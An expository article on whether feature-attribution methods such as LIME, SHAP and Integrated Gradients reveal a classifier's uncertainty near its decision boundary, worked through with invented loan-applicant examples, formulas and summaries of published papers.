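# Whether local explanations show or hide a model's uncertainty near a decision boundary

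## Class probabilities, decision boundaries and local explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and most return a probability for each class rather than just naming one class. The rule a classifier learns is often too complicated for anyone to understand, so researchers have built methods that produce local explanations, each of which explains a single prediction. A local explanation is usually a list of features (such as words, pixels or blood values) with a signed number for each. This number, called the feature's attribution, is how far the feature moved the output up or down.

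The 2016 blog post *LIME*, by one of the inventors of the explanation method of the same name, explains a borderline prediction. The author trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The forest classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly. It gave one post a probability of 0.57 for atheism and 0.43 for Christianity. The explanation listed six words, each with a weight. Two of them, "Host" and "NNTP", have nothing to do with religion. The author read their weights as changes in probability, so removing both words should lower the probability of atheism to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

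The author argued that the forest had reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. But a reader who saw only the words and weights, and not the 0.57, could not tell that the model was almost evenly split, because weights of 0.14 and 0.12 could just as well accompany a probability of 0.97. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that an explanation of a highly uncertain prediction may convey false confidence and lead people to rely on it. Others hope that explanations of uncertain predictions will naturally look ambivalent.

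### Probability, log-odds and the boundary

Write $p$ for the probability that a two-class model gives to one class, so that the other class gets $1-p$. The model predicts whichever class has more, and the probability of that class is the model's confidence. (A person's own certainty is a separate matter, and goes here by the name of the reader's confidence.)

Many models work in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than probabilities. Log-odds are zero when $p$ is one half, positive above it and negative below. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near one half. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.08 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.97 to 0.99 adds about 1.12. A neural network typically computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. With two classes, the difference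 between the raw scores is the log-odds. Explanation methods differ in which of these numbers they explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), takes the score before softmax as the output to explain, whereas the original LIME paper takes the probability.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) define it for two classes as all the points where the model's output equals one half. With more classes, the two highest probabilities are equal at the boundary and can be well below one half. For example, an input with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 is on the boundary.

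"Near the boundary" can therefore mean having nearly even class probabilities or being a short distance from the boundary in input space, and an input can meet one condition without the other. Take a model with one feature $x$, a boundary at zero, and log-odds equal to $kx$. If $k$ is 30, an input at $x = 0.1$ has log-odds of 3 and a probability of 95%, even though a small change in $x$ would change its class. If $k$ is 0.02, an input at $x = 4$ has log-odds of 0.08 and a probability of 52%, despite being much farther from the boundary. Distance also depends on units. If a weight is recorded in grams instead of kilograms and the model is rescaled to match, every distance along that feature grows a thousandfold but the probabilities stay the same. From here on, a near-boundary case is an input whose two leading classes have almost equal probability, whatever its distance from the boundary.

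### Three kinds of doubt

A near-even probability is only one reason to doubt a prediction. The model may also have been trained on too few similar inputs, or its probabilities may be systematically too high or too low.

Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from the data, and epistemic, which comes from the model. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to choose which kind of explanation to give. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when two classes overlap in the data. For example, the same symptoms go with flu in some patients and a cold in others, and data from more patients of the same kind would not settle which illness a patient has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from insufficient training, as when a model has seen too few examples to tell the classes apart. A model can return a near-even probability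 such as 0.52 for either reason, so the probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

A model's lack of knowledge does not reliably push its predicted probability towards one half. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, a review of 92 papers, that models tend to interpolate well where training data are dense and that uncertainty is typically high where feature values are sparse or out of range. The predicted probability may not reflect this uncertainty. Suppose the log-odds in the one-feature model equal $x$ and every training example lies between −3 and 3. At $x = 10$ the model returns a probability of 99.995%, although there is no training example within seven units. By contrast, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) describe in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* a support vector machine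 (a classifier that scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples) whose score tends to zero away from the data. A model may therefore look certain or undecided far from its training data, depending on its mathematical form.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. Among all the inputs to which it gives a class a probability of 0.7, about 70% belong to that class. A model that is right on only 800 of the 1,000 cases to which it gave 95% is overconfident. A model can also be underconfident, in which case a 52% prediction may be much more reliable than it seems. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so nobody can check it on a single one.

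The main subject here is the near-even probability. An explanation of the probability might be expected to show this kind of uncertainty, because it is already present in the number being explained. When a model gives 99% to the wrong class, there is no near-even split for an explanation to reveal. A faithful explanation of that prediction will show little uncertainty because the output showed little, so catching the mistake will require something other than a better attribution.

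### Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The gradient is the simplest attribution. Baehrens and colleagues compute the slope of a model's probability function at one input with respect to each feature, which gives one number per feature. Its sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how fast. In their illustration, which separates a triangular cluster of points from its surroundings, the gradients are large at the transition between the classes and very small near the edges of the plot. Because a gradient describes sensitivity to small changes, it can be a poor guide to what produced the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero,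 so it attributes none of the rise to the network's only feature.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a second input, the baseline, to stand for the absence of the features: a black image, say, in object recognition. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by how far each feature travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

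$F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the sum takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The result is again one signed number per feature, but the numbers account for the change in output between the baseline and the input instead of the slope at a single point.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from "I hate this movie", then runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability. It fits a linear model to those probabilities, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and limits the linear model to a handful of features so that a person can understand it. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. In the paper's medical example,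 a model predicts flu; sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME also accepts a classifier that returns only a yes or a no. In that case LIME never receives the probability, and only changes of class among the altered copies can hint that it was near even.

SHAP, the work of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Imagine that the features become known one at a time, in random order, and note how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The average of that change over all possible orders is the feature's attribution:

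$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a group of features that have already been added, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only those features are known. The term in brackets is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$.

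Models usually cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills them in with values drawn from a reference distribution. The common version draws from the whole population. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) describes this version as copying some features from the case being explained to a random individual, then copying feature $i$ as well. The attribution for feature $i$ is the expected change in output from that last step. An alternative draws only from individuals who match the case on the features already copied. When features are correlated, the two versions give different attributions for the same prediction.

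Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating $v$ for every group of features, and 20 features form more than a million groups. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

### The sum rule

Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP values share a property that much of the later argument depends on. Baseline output plus attributions equals the explained output:

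$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness. The attributions are added to $\phi_0$, which is the output at the chosen baseline input for Integrated Gradients and the average output over the reference distribution for SHAP. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. An attribution of 0.14 is then a definite part of the difference between the model's output and $\phi_0$, whereas without completeness it could only be judged large or small relative to other attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the property clearly desirable when people use a model's score as a quantity and not just to pick the top label. Near-boundary cases fit that description because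 the top label hides how the probability is split between the classes.

Plain gradients do not satisfy the sum rule and were not designed to. LIME's explanation has the right form, a constant plus a weight for each feature, but it is fitted to the altered copies on average, so it may not match the model's prediction for the original input. Lundberg and Lee attribute this failure to LIME's settings, which were chosen by rule of thumb. They show that the same regression computes Shapley values if the copies are given one particular weighting and the number of features is not limited.

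The rule fixes the total but not how a method divides it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features and outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. The Shapley value does the same, because the first feature added changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each averages one half over the two orders. From a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both Integrated Gradients results are correct because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

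### Doubt about the prediction and doubt about the explanation

The types of uncertainty discussed so far concern which class is right, and are together called predictive uncertainty. Attributions also have explanation uncertainty, which is uncertainty about their own values. For example, two runs of LIME on the same patient may rank the symptoms differently.

Förster and colleagues sort the literature by four sources of uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human who reads the result. The first two affect the prediction, and the third affects the explanation. They found that researchers had mostly studied the four separately, and that most widely used explanation methods give a single value per feature with no indication of how much it might vary. Hill and colleagues divide explanation uncertainty further, into noise from the explainer's estimation and uncertainty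 from the shape of the nearby decision boundary, so the explanation's reliability depends partly on the model.

Papers disagree about how closely an explanation's uncertainty is related to the model's. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that the two may have no direct link. Terminology is part of the problem, because some work on explanations uses "aleatoric" for how much an explanation varies with the input and "epistemic" for how much it varies between runs, while both words mean something different for predictions. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, on tabular data, a model's epistemic uncertainty correlates strongly enough with the stability of its explanations to serve as a quick proxy for it. However, this finding concerns epistemic uncertainty and does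 not automatically apply to near-even probabilities.

Error bars on an attribution are no substitute for the class probability, because a prediction can be uncertain while its attributions are stable, or the reverse. For example, if a model's log-odds are a weighted sum of its features, its SHAP values can be computed exactly from a fixed reference distribution. Even at a predicted probability of one half, where the class is most uncertain, these attributions are the same on every run and change only slightly for a slightly different input. By contrast, when LIME uses only a few dozen altered copies of an input to explain a 99% prediction from a complicated model, the attributions may change from run to run even though the prediction does not.

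## How attributions add up to a near-even prediction

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, suggested that when a model is unsure, there might be no feature that makes a strong contribution. The explanation would then look ambivalent, and a person who saw only weak contributions would know to be careful. They offered this as a possibility rather than a finding. Whether an uncertain prediction must have only weak contributions is a matter of arithmetic, and a small invented model shows how the suggestion can fail.

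### Three loan applicants

Suppose a model predicts whether a lender will approve a loan, using the applicant's income, years in the current job, existing debt and missed payments. The model is additive in log-odds, so each feature adds its own amount to the log-odds of approval, whatever values the other features have. The baseline is the average log-odds over all applicants, −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.27.

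| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Missed payments | Sum of attributions | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| B | +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +3.5 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| C | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

A and C have the same near-even probability for different reasons. A is a conflict case, in which high income pushes the prediction strongly towards approval while debt and missed payments push it away. C is a weak-evidence case, in which all four features push the prediction slightly towards approval and together barely make up for the low baseline.

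Income's attribution for A is more than three times the size of any other, yet the model is almost evenly split. Income also has the largest attribution for B, with the same value, but B's probability is 92%. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that in a logistic regression with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature in log-odds is its coefficient times its distance from its average. The other features don't affect this value, so two applicants with the same income get the same attribution for income, however different the rest of their records.

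The rule also fails in the other direction, because a confident prediction can come from many small contributions. If the model has ten features and each contributes +0.35, the log-odds are again 2.5 and the probability is 92%, although no single attribution is as large as C's +0.4 for income.

A's prediction depends more on individual features than C's does. If A's income contributed nothing, the probability would fall to 13%, and if A's debt contributed nothing, it would rise to 67%. Removing the contribution of any one of C's features would give a probability between 43% and 50%. A reviewer would therefore benefit from checking A's income and debt figures, whereas no single correction of this kind would change C's probability much. The attributions show this difference, which the probability of 52.5% does not, but they are not a reliable sign of uncertainty.

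### Counting from the baseline

A prediction is near even when the attributions and the baseline together sum to almost zero. The attributions for A and for C sum to +1.1, and adding the baseline of −1.0 brings each total to +0.1. If an applicant's attributions alone sum to zero, the prediction equals the baseline, with log-odds of −1.0 and a 73% probability of refusal.

Leaving out the baseline is more misleading when one class is rare. Suppose a fraud detector has a baseline of 1%, or −4.6 in log-odds. If it gives a payment a 50% probability of fraud, the attributions for that payment sum to +4.6. Without the baseline, they look like overwhelming evidence of fraud.

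Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by drawing the baseline as an extra bar in their chart of attributions. On such a chart, A's bars would come to 2.2 in favour of approval and 2.1 against. Without the extra bar they would come to 2.2 and 1.1, which looks like a fairly comfortable approval. (Whether people actually add up the bars is a separate question.)

Another remedy is to move the baseline to the decision boundary, where the model's output favours neither choice, as *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues. The attributions then sum to the log-odds, so a sum of zero means an even split. However, as the paper acknowledges, infinitely many inputs lie on the boundary. Choosing a different one changes the individual attributions but not their sum.

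The table below shows how much this matters in the loan model. It lists the attributions for A and C, first against all applicants and then against two invented groups of borderline applicants, each with average log-odds of zero. The attributions are in the same order as before: income, years in job, debt, missed payments.

| Reference group | Baseline | Applicant A | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
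| All applicants | −1.0 | +2.0, +0.2, −0.6, −0.5 | +0.4, +0.3, +0.3, +0.1 |
| Borderline, somewhat better paid | 0.0 | +1.2, +0.1, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.4, +0.2, +0.3, 0.0 |
| Borderline, very well paid, newer in their jobs and deeper in debt | 0.0 | 0.0, +0.7, −0.1, −0.5 | −1.6, +0.8, +0.8, +0.1 |

Both applicants' attributions sum to 0.1 against either borderline group, but switching groups changes C's income from the most favorable feature of the application to the least favorable. Against the very well paid group, C becomes the conflict case, and A's income has an attribution of zero. Whether an applicant counts as a case of "conflict" or "weak evidence" therefore depends on the reference distribution. Below, A and C keep their labels from the original baseline.

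In an additive model, changing the reference moves every applicant's attribution for a given feature by the same amount. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for weighted naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up a log-odds contribution from each feature. The raw contributions differ from the Shapley values by a shift that is the same for every individual. The difference between two people's attributions for a feature therefore stays the same when the reference changes. For example, A's income attribution is 1.6 higher than C's in every row of the table.

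Models with interactions between features offer no such guarantee. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained boosted decision trees on simulated credit records and explained why the model declined certain applicants. They compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, with estimated log-odds of default no more than 0.3 below the cutoff. The attributions thus sum to roughly the applicant's distance from the cutoff, measured in log-odds. (A lender's cutoff need not be at a probability of one half, so an applicant can be close to it without being a near-boundary case in the sense used here.)

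Sudjianto and Burakov chose the 50 either at random from those who had just passed or by similarity to the applicant according to the model's trees. For one applicant with a serious missed payment, comparison with the random group gave late payments an attribution of +1.87 and credit-card borrowing −0.07. Comparison with the similar group gave late payments +0.61 and credit-card borrowing +1.14. The total was about 1.75 both times. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so late payments no longer set this applicant apart. However, the group used only 27% of its available credit on average, while the applicant used 53%. They picked this applicant because the change was pronounced. Still, the leading reason changed for 32% of the declined applicants.

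They treat the choice of group as a policy decision for the lender, since it can't be derived mathematically. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the American rule on credit decisions, accept comparisons with more than one group, including applicants at or slightly above the passing score and all applicants.

A neutral baseline would avoid the problem, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that one may not exist. It gives the example of a linear model of height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, the attributions depend on which gender the programmer coded as zero, although the model is the same either way. Using the average as the baseline removes that problem but is not a safe default. On a German credit dataset, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) found that zero and average baselines usually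 gave results that conflicted with those of the other methods it tried.

Standard tests of explanation quality don't necessarily show which baseline is right. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that solve physical equations, found that the choice of baseline made no meaningful difference to its faithfulness scores, even though the two baselines gave very different attributions for one fluid-flow example. The paper recommends choosing a baseline case by case.

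The baseline can also change without anyone saying so. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) studies credit models much like the invented one. It explains a logistic regression by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, and a boosted-tree model by SHAP. The products measure differences from an applicant whose features are all zero, while the SHAP values measure differences from SHAP's own baseline. The same applicant could get a large positive total from one method and a negative total from the other, even if both models gave the same probability.

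### Log-odds or probability

Everything so far has used log-odds. The sum rule holds for probabilities as well, but the attributions are different numbers and can give a different impression. To compare the two scales fairly, replace the population with a single reference applicant whose log-odds are −1.0, so that both explanations start from the same point. The Shapley values of the probability are then:

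| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Missed payments | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.431 | +0.040 | −0.117 | −0.098 | +0.256 | 0.525 |
| B | +0.388 | +0.216 | +0.067 | −0.016 | +0.655 | 0.924 |
| C | +0.093 | +0.070 | +0.070 | +0.023 | +0.256 | 0.525 |

The attributions for income are no longer equal. A's is larger, so the less certain prediction now has the stronger leading feature. In many of the orders the Shapley value averages over, B's other features have already raised the probability to where the curve flattens before income is added, so income adds less. A's other features mostly hold the probability down, so income can raise it more.

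When the reference is a whole population, the starting points in log-odds and in probability can correspond to different predictions. Sudjianto and Burakov give a simple case in which log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is only 0.74. A person with log-odds of 2 would have attributions that sum to zero in log-odds and to +0.14 in probability.

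Kumar and Chandran show how the choice between log-odds and probability affects individual attributions, using a person whose features are all exactly average in a population where the average log-odds are positive. Every attribution is zero in log-odds but positive in probability, because learning that a feature is average rules out more extreme values, and above one half the low values pull the average probability down more than the high ones pull it up. They also find regions where switching scales changes the sign of a feature's attribution or which feature matters most. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports a similar change in the ranking of features over many predictions.

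Kumar and Chandran consider a third output, the bare decision to approve or refuse, with approval scored as 1 and refusal as 0. With the same single reference applicant, whom the model refuses, the attributions sum to exactly 1 for each of A, B and C, so the total no longer shows the probability. The total also jumps at the boundary. If A earned slightly less and income added 1.8 to the log-odds instead of 2.0, the probability would fall only from 0.525 to 0.475, but the attributions of the decision would sum to 0 instead of 1. The attribution for debt would go from −0.08 to −0.33 even though the debt had not changed.

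There are good arguments for explaining log-odds instead of probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), a study of language models that return class probabilities directly instead of generating text, describes a medical note with two warning signs, either of which would justify immediate treatment. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation of the probability makes the sign look unimportant. The same 1.7 drop in log-odds would lower applicant A's probability from 0.525 to 0.168, nearly eight times as large a drop in probability.

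Delaunay tested this by planting rules in the model's instructions, such as one that made either of two code words trigger an alarm. For these either-or rules, Shapley values in log-odds recovered the interaction between the words in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 82% for Shapley values in probability. When the output was further from 0 or 1, the two scales often performed comparably. This makes sense because near one half the probability is almost linear in the log-odds, $p \approx 0.5 + z/4$, where $z$ is the log-odds. The scale therefore matters less when comparing two near-boundary cases than when comparing a near-boundary case with a confident one.

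Many explanations of neural networks use the raw score of a single class before softmax, rather than log-odds or probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same amount to every class's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that amount varies with the input, two networks can return identical probabilities everywhere and still have very different raw-score explanations. A feature that raises every class's score equally can look important although it has no effect on the prediction. With two classes, log-odds avoid this problem because the common amount cancels.

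*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attribution methods generally do not distinguish clearly between explaining raw scores and explaining probabilities. It also found that no output suited every method. Heatmap methods based on class activations tended to do better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with raw scores, and plain gradient methods fluctuated. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does not compare the sizes of attributions across models whose outputs are on different scales, and compares only rankings within each model. The same caution applies to judging a model's uncertainty from the size of its attributions.

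### Why probability gradients grow near the boundary

For gradients, the effect of the output scale has a simple formula. Write $z$ for the log-odds, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p),$$

and by the chain rule, for any feature $x_i$,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at the boundary, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident. For A it is 0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.249, and for B it is about 0.070. Suppose the log-odds are linear in the features and rise by 0.5 for every extra £10,000 of income. That slope is the same for every applicant, but the slope of the probability is about 0.125 for A and 0.035 for B. The ratio is about 3.6 for every feature, so raw probability gradients are that many times larger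 for A, the applicant the model is less certain about.

Uncertainty therefore does affect the raw gradients, but it makes them larger, which misleads anyone who takes a strong map to mean a confident model. The map's strength is also hard to interpret because it depends on the slope of the log-odds as well, and outside linear models that slope varies from input to input. A weak map can come from a confident prediction or from a part of the input space where the model responds little to any feature. Since $p(1-p)$ multiplies every feature's gradient equally, it doesn't change their relative sizes, and rescaling each map to the same maximum removes its effect.

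Gradient maps are also identical for A and C in the linear model, on either the log-odds or the probability scale, because the two cases have the same slope in log-odds and the same probability. Strong opposing features differ from uniformly weak ones in how far each feature is from its reference value, and a gradient does not include that distance.

When the model is very confident, the factor can erase an explanation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows an image that a network classified as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. A heatmap based on the gradient of the probability failed to highlight the animal, but one based on the raw score did highlight it. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas, who generally prefer probabilities, accept that methods using the gradient at a single point may do better with raw scores.

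Integrated Gradients has less of this problem because it averages the slope along the whole path from the baseline to the input. In the linear loan model, with the single reference applicant as the baseline, the average of $p(1-p)$ along the path is the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds. This average is 0.256/1.1, or 0.233, for A and 0.655/3.5, or 0.187, for B. Income adds 2.0 to the log-odds of both, so its attribution is 0.47 for A and 0.37 for B. The attribution of this leading feature is still larger for A, the near-even case, but by a factor of 1.2 instead of 3.6.

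### Three classes

A top probability of 0.50 means a tie when there are two classes, but not necessarily when there are three. If the three probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the top two classes are almost tied and the third is very unlikely. If they are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the top class is twice as probable as either of the others, although the model still gives it only an even chance of being right.

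In an explanation of the top class, the baseline and attributions add up to the same total for both inputs. That total is 0.50 if the output is the class's probability, and zero if the output is the log-odds of the class against all the others combined, which Delaunay uses for three or more classes. The totals differ only if the explained output is instead the log of the ratio between the top class's probability and its nearest rival's. That log ratio is $\ln(0.50/0.49)$, or about 0.02, for the first input and $\ln(0.50/0.25)$, or about 0.69, for the second.

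The attributions of individual features can still differ, because they depend on which classes each feature helps. Cai derives the relation for gradient heatmaps. Write $E_k$ for the heatmap of class $k$'s raw score. The heatmap of the probability of class $c$ is then

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k).$$

Each rival's heatmap is subtracted from the top class's, and the difference is weighted according to the rival's probability. For the nearly tied input, the weights are 0.245 and 0.005, so the result is almost entirely a contrast between the two leading classes. For the other input, both weights are 0.125. The weights add up to 0.25 in both cases, which is again $p(1-p)$.

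A feature can therefore matter a great deal to both leading classes and still receive a very small attribution. *ECSEL* (2026) states that, in its own type of classifier, a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the average effect over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a feature might raise the scores of the two leading classes by one unit each and leave the third unchanged. For the nearly tied input, the average effect is 0.99 and the gradient of the top class's probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99), or 0.005. For the other input, the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.125. The feature barely shows in the first explanation because it supports the second class as strongly as the top class. A feature that favours only the top class has a gradient of 0.25 for both inputs, so if such a feature leads the explanation, its strength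 does not distinguish a near tie from a two-to-one lead.

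## Whether an attribution registers how far away the boundary is

A person who learns that income supported a loan approval may also want to know how much lower their income could have been before the model refused the loan. Attributions can add up correctly without containing that information. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues examined how local LIME and SHAP are, using a two-feature model where readers can see the distance to the boundary and check whether the attributions reflect it.

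### SHAP on both sides of a jump

The model's output is $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. Every explained input has $x_2 = 2$, so the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ rises above 0. This jump is at the decision boundary if the sign of the output determines the class. The reference values for both features come from a standard normal distribution.

SHAP needs the expected output for each group of known features. The average of $x_2^2$ over the references is 1, and half of the reference values of $x_1$ are positive, which gives:

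| Known features | Expected output if $x_1$ is positive | Expected output if $x_1$ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | −1 |
| $x_2$ only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | −4 |

When $x_1$ is positive, learning it first raises the expected output by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. Learning it after $x_2$ raises the expected output by 6, from 2 to 8. Both orders are equally likely, so the attribution of $x_1$ is the average of these changes, +3.75. When $x_1$ is negative, the changes are −1.5 and −6, and the attribution is −3.75.

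These values are the same whether $x_1$ is 0.01 or 3. For any input, SHAP fills in an unknown $x_1$ with values from the whole population, half of which is on each side of the jump. Once $x_1$ is known, the model uses only its sign.

The model's output does not contain the distance to the boundary either. It is 8 at both 0.01 and 3, and SHAP only divides the difference between the output and the baseline among the features. In a model with a gradual slope, the attribution would change with $x_1$, but in a linear model, for example, it would depend on the feature's distance from its average, not from the boundary.

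### LIME's bins

LIME also gave $x_1$ a constant attribution on each side of the jump, but for a different reason. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain that the standard version for tabular data first divides each feature's range into quantile bins, which hold equal shares of the data. To make an altered copy of the input, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from it. It then replaces the value with 1 if the bin matches the original input's bin and with 0 if it doesn't. LIME fits a linear model to these ones and zeros, and that model serves as the explanation. Two inputs that share every bin therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

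With four bins and standard normal data, the bin edges are at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The jump happens to be on an edge, so LIME's attributions at least differ between the two sides. If the jump were at 0.3, inputs at 0.1 and 0.5 would share a bin and get the same explanation, although the model's outputs would be −4 and 8.

LIME's weighting of the copies does not restore the distance information lost in binning, because the weight depends on how many bins a copy shares with the input. For an input of (1, 1, 1), a copy at (1, 1, 10,000) gets more weight than a copy at (1, 2, 2), since it matches on two features instead of one.

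### Neighbourhood SHAP

The remedy that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps the Shapley calculation but gives each reference point $x^*$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the input:

$$w(x^*) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x^*)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The expected output for a group of known features becomes a weighted average in which similar individuals count most. The same paper also proposes Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary SHAP values of many inputs, again giving nearby inputs more weight.

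The table gives the attribution of $x_1$ in the two-feature model under each method, calculated with a bandwidth of 0.5.

| $x_1$ | Output | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 3.75 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.75 | 0.99 | 2.62 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 3.75 | 0.04 | 3.18 |

Attributions from both new methods change with distance from the boundary, but in opposite directions. Neighbourhood SHAP gives $x_1$ a large attribution near the jump because many of the input's neighbours are on the other side, where the output is much lower. At 1.0, nearly all the neighbours are on the same side as the input, so the attribution is close to zero. Smoothed SHAP's attribution shrinks near the jump because it averages positive attributions from the right with negative ones from the left. A reader who takes small attributions as a sign of uncertainty would therefore interpret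 Smoothed SHAP correctly here but misread Neighbourhood SHAP.

A sudden jump is also the easiest case for Neighbourhood SHAP. We can use the same references and bandwidth to explain the probability from the earlier one-feature classifier, which has log-odds of $30x$. At $x = 0.1$, the probability is 95% and the neighbours average about 60%, so the attribution is 0.35. At $x = 1$, the probability and the neighbours' average are both close to 100%, so the attribution is below 0.01. At $x = 0.0027$, the probability is 52% and the neighbours average about 50%, so the attribution is 0.02. The near-even prediction and the distant, confident one both get attributions close to zero because each output is close to its neighbours' average. Only the baseline, which is that average, distinguishes them, at 0.50 for the near-even prediction and nearly 1 for the confident one.

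That baseline is different for every input, since the attributions sum to the output minus the average over the neighbourhood. The method becomes ordinary SHAP as the bandwidth grows, and all the attributions go to zero as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. Because the totals differ, the paper suggests dividing each set of attributions by the sum of their absolute values (or by their standard deviation) before comparing them with SHAP values. But this removes the overall size of the attributions, and with a single feature the rescaled attribution is always 1 or −1, however far away the boundary is.

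A narrow bandwidth also increases the variance of the estimates, because few reference points have any real weight, particularly where data are sparse. The paper suggests choosing the bandwidth so that the nearest 25% of points never hold more than 75% of the weight. It also suggests plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which takes little extra computation because the model's outputs can be reused and only the weights change.

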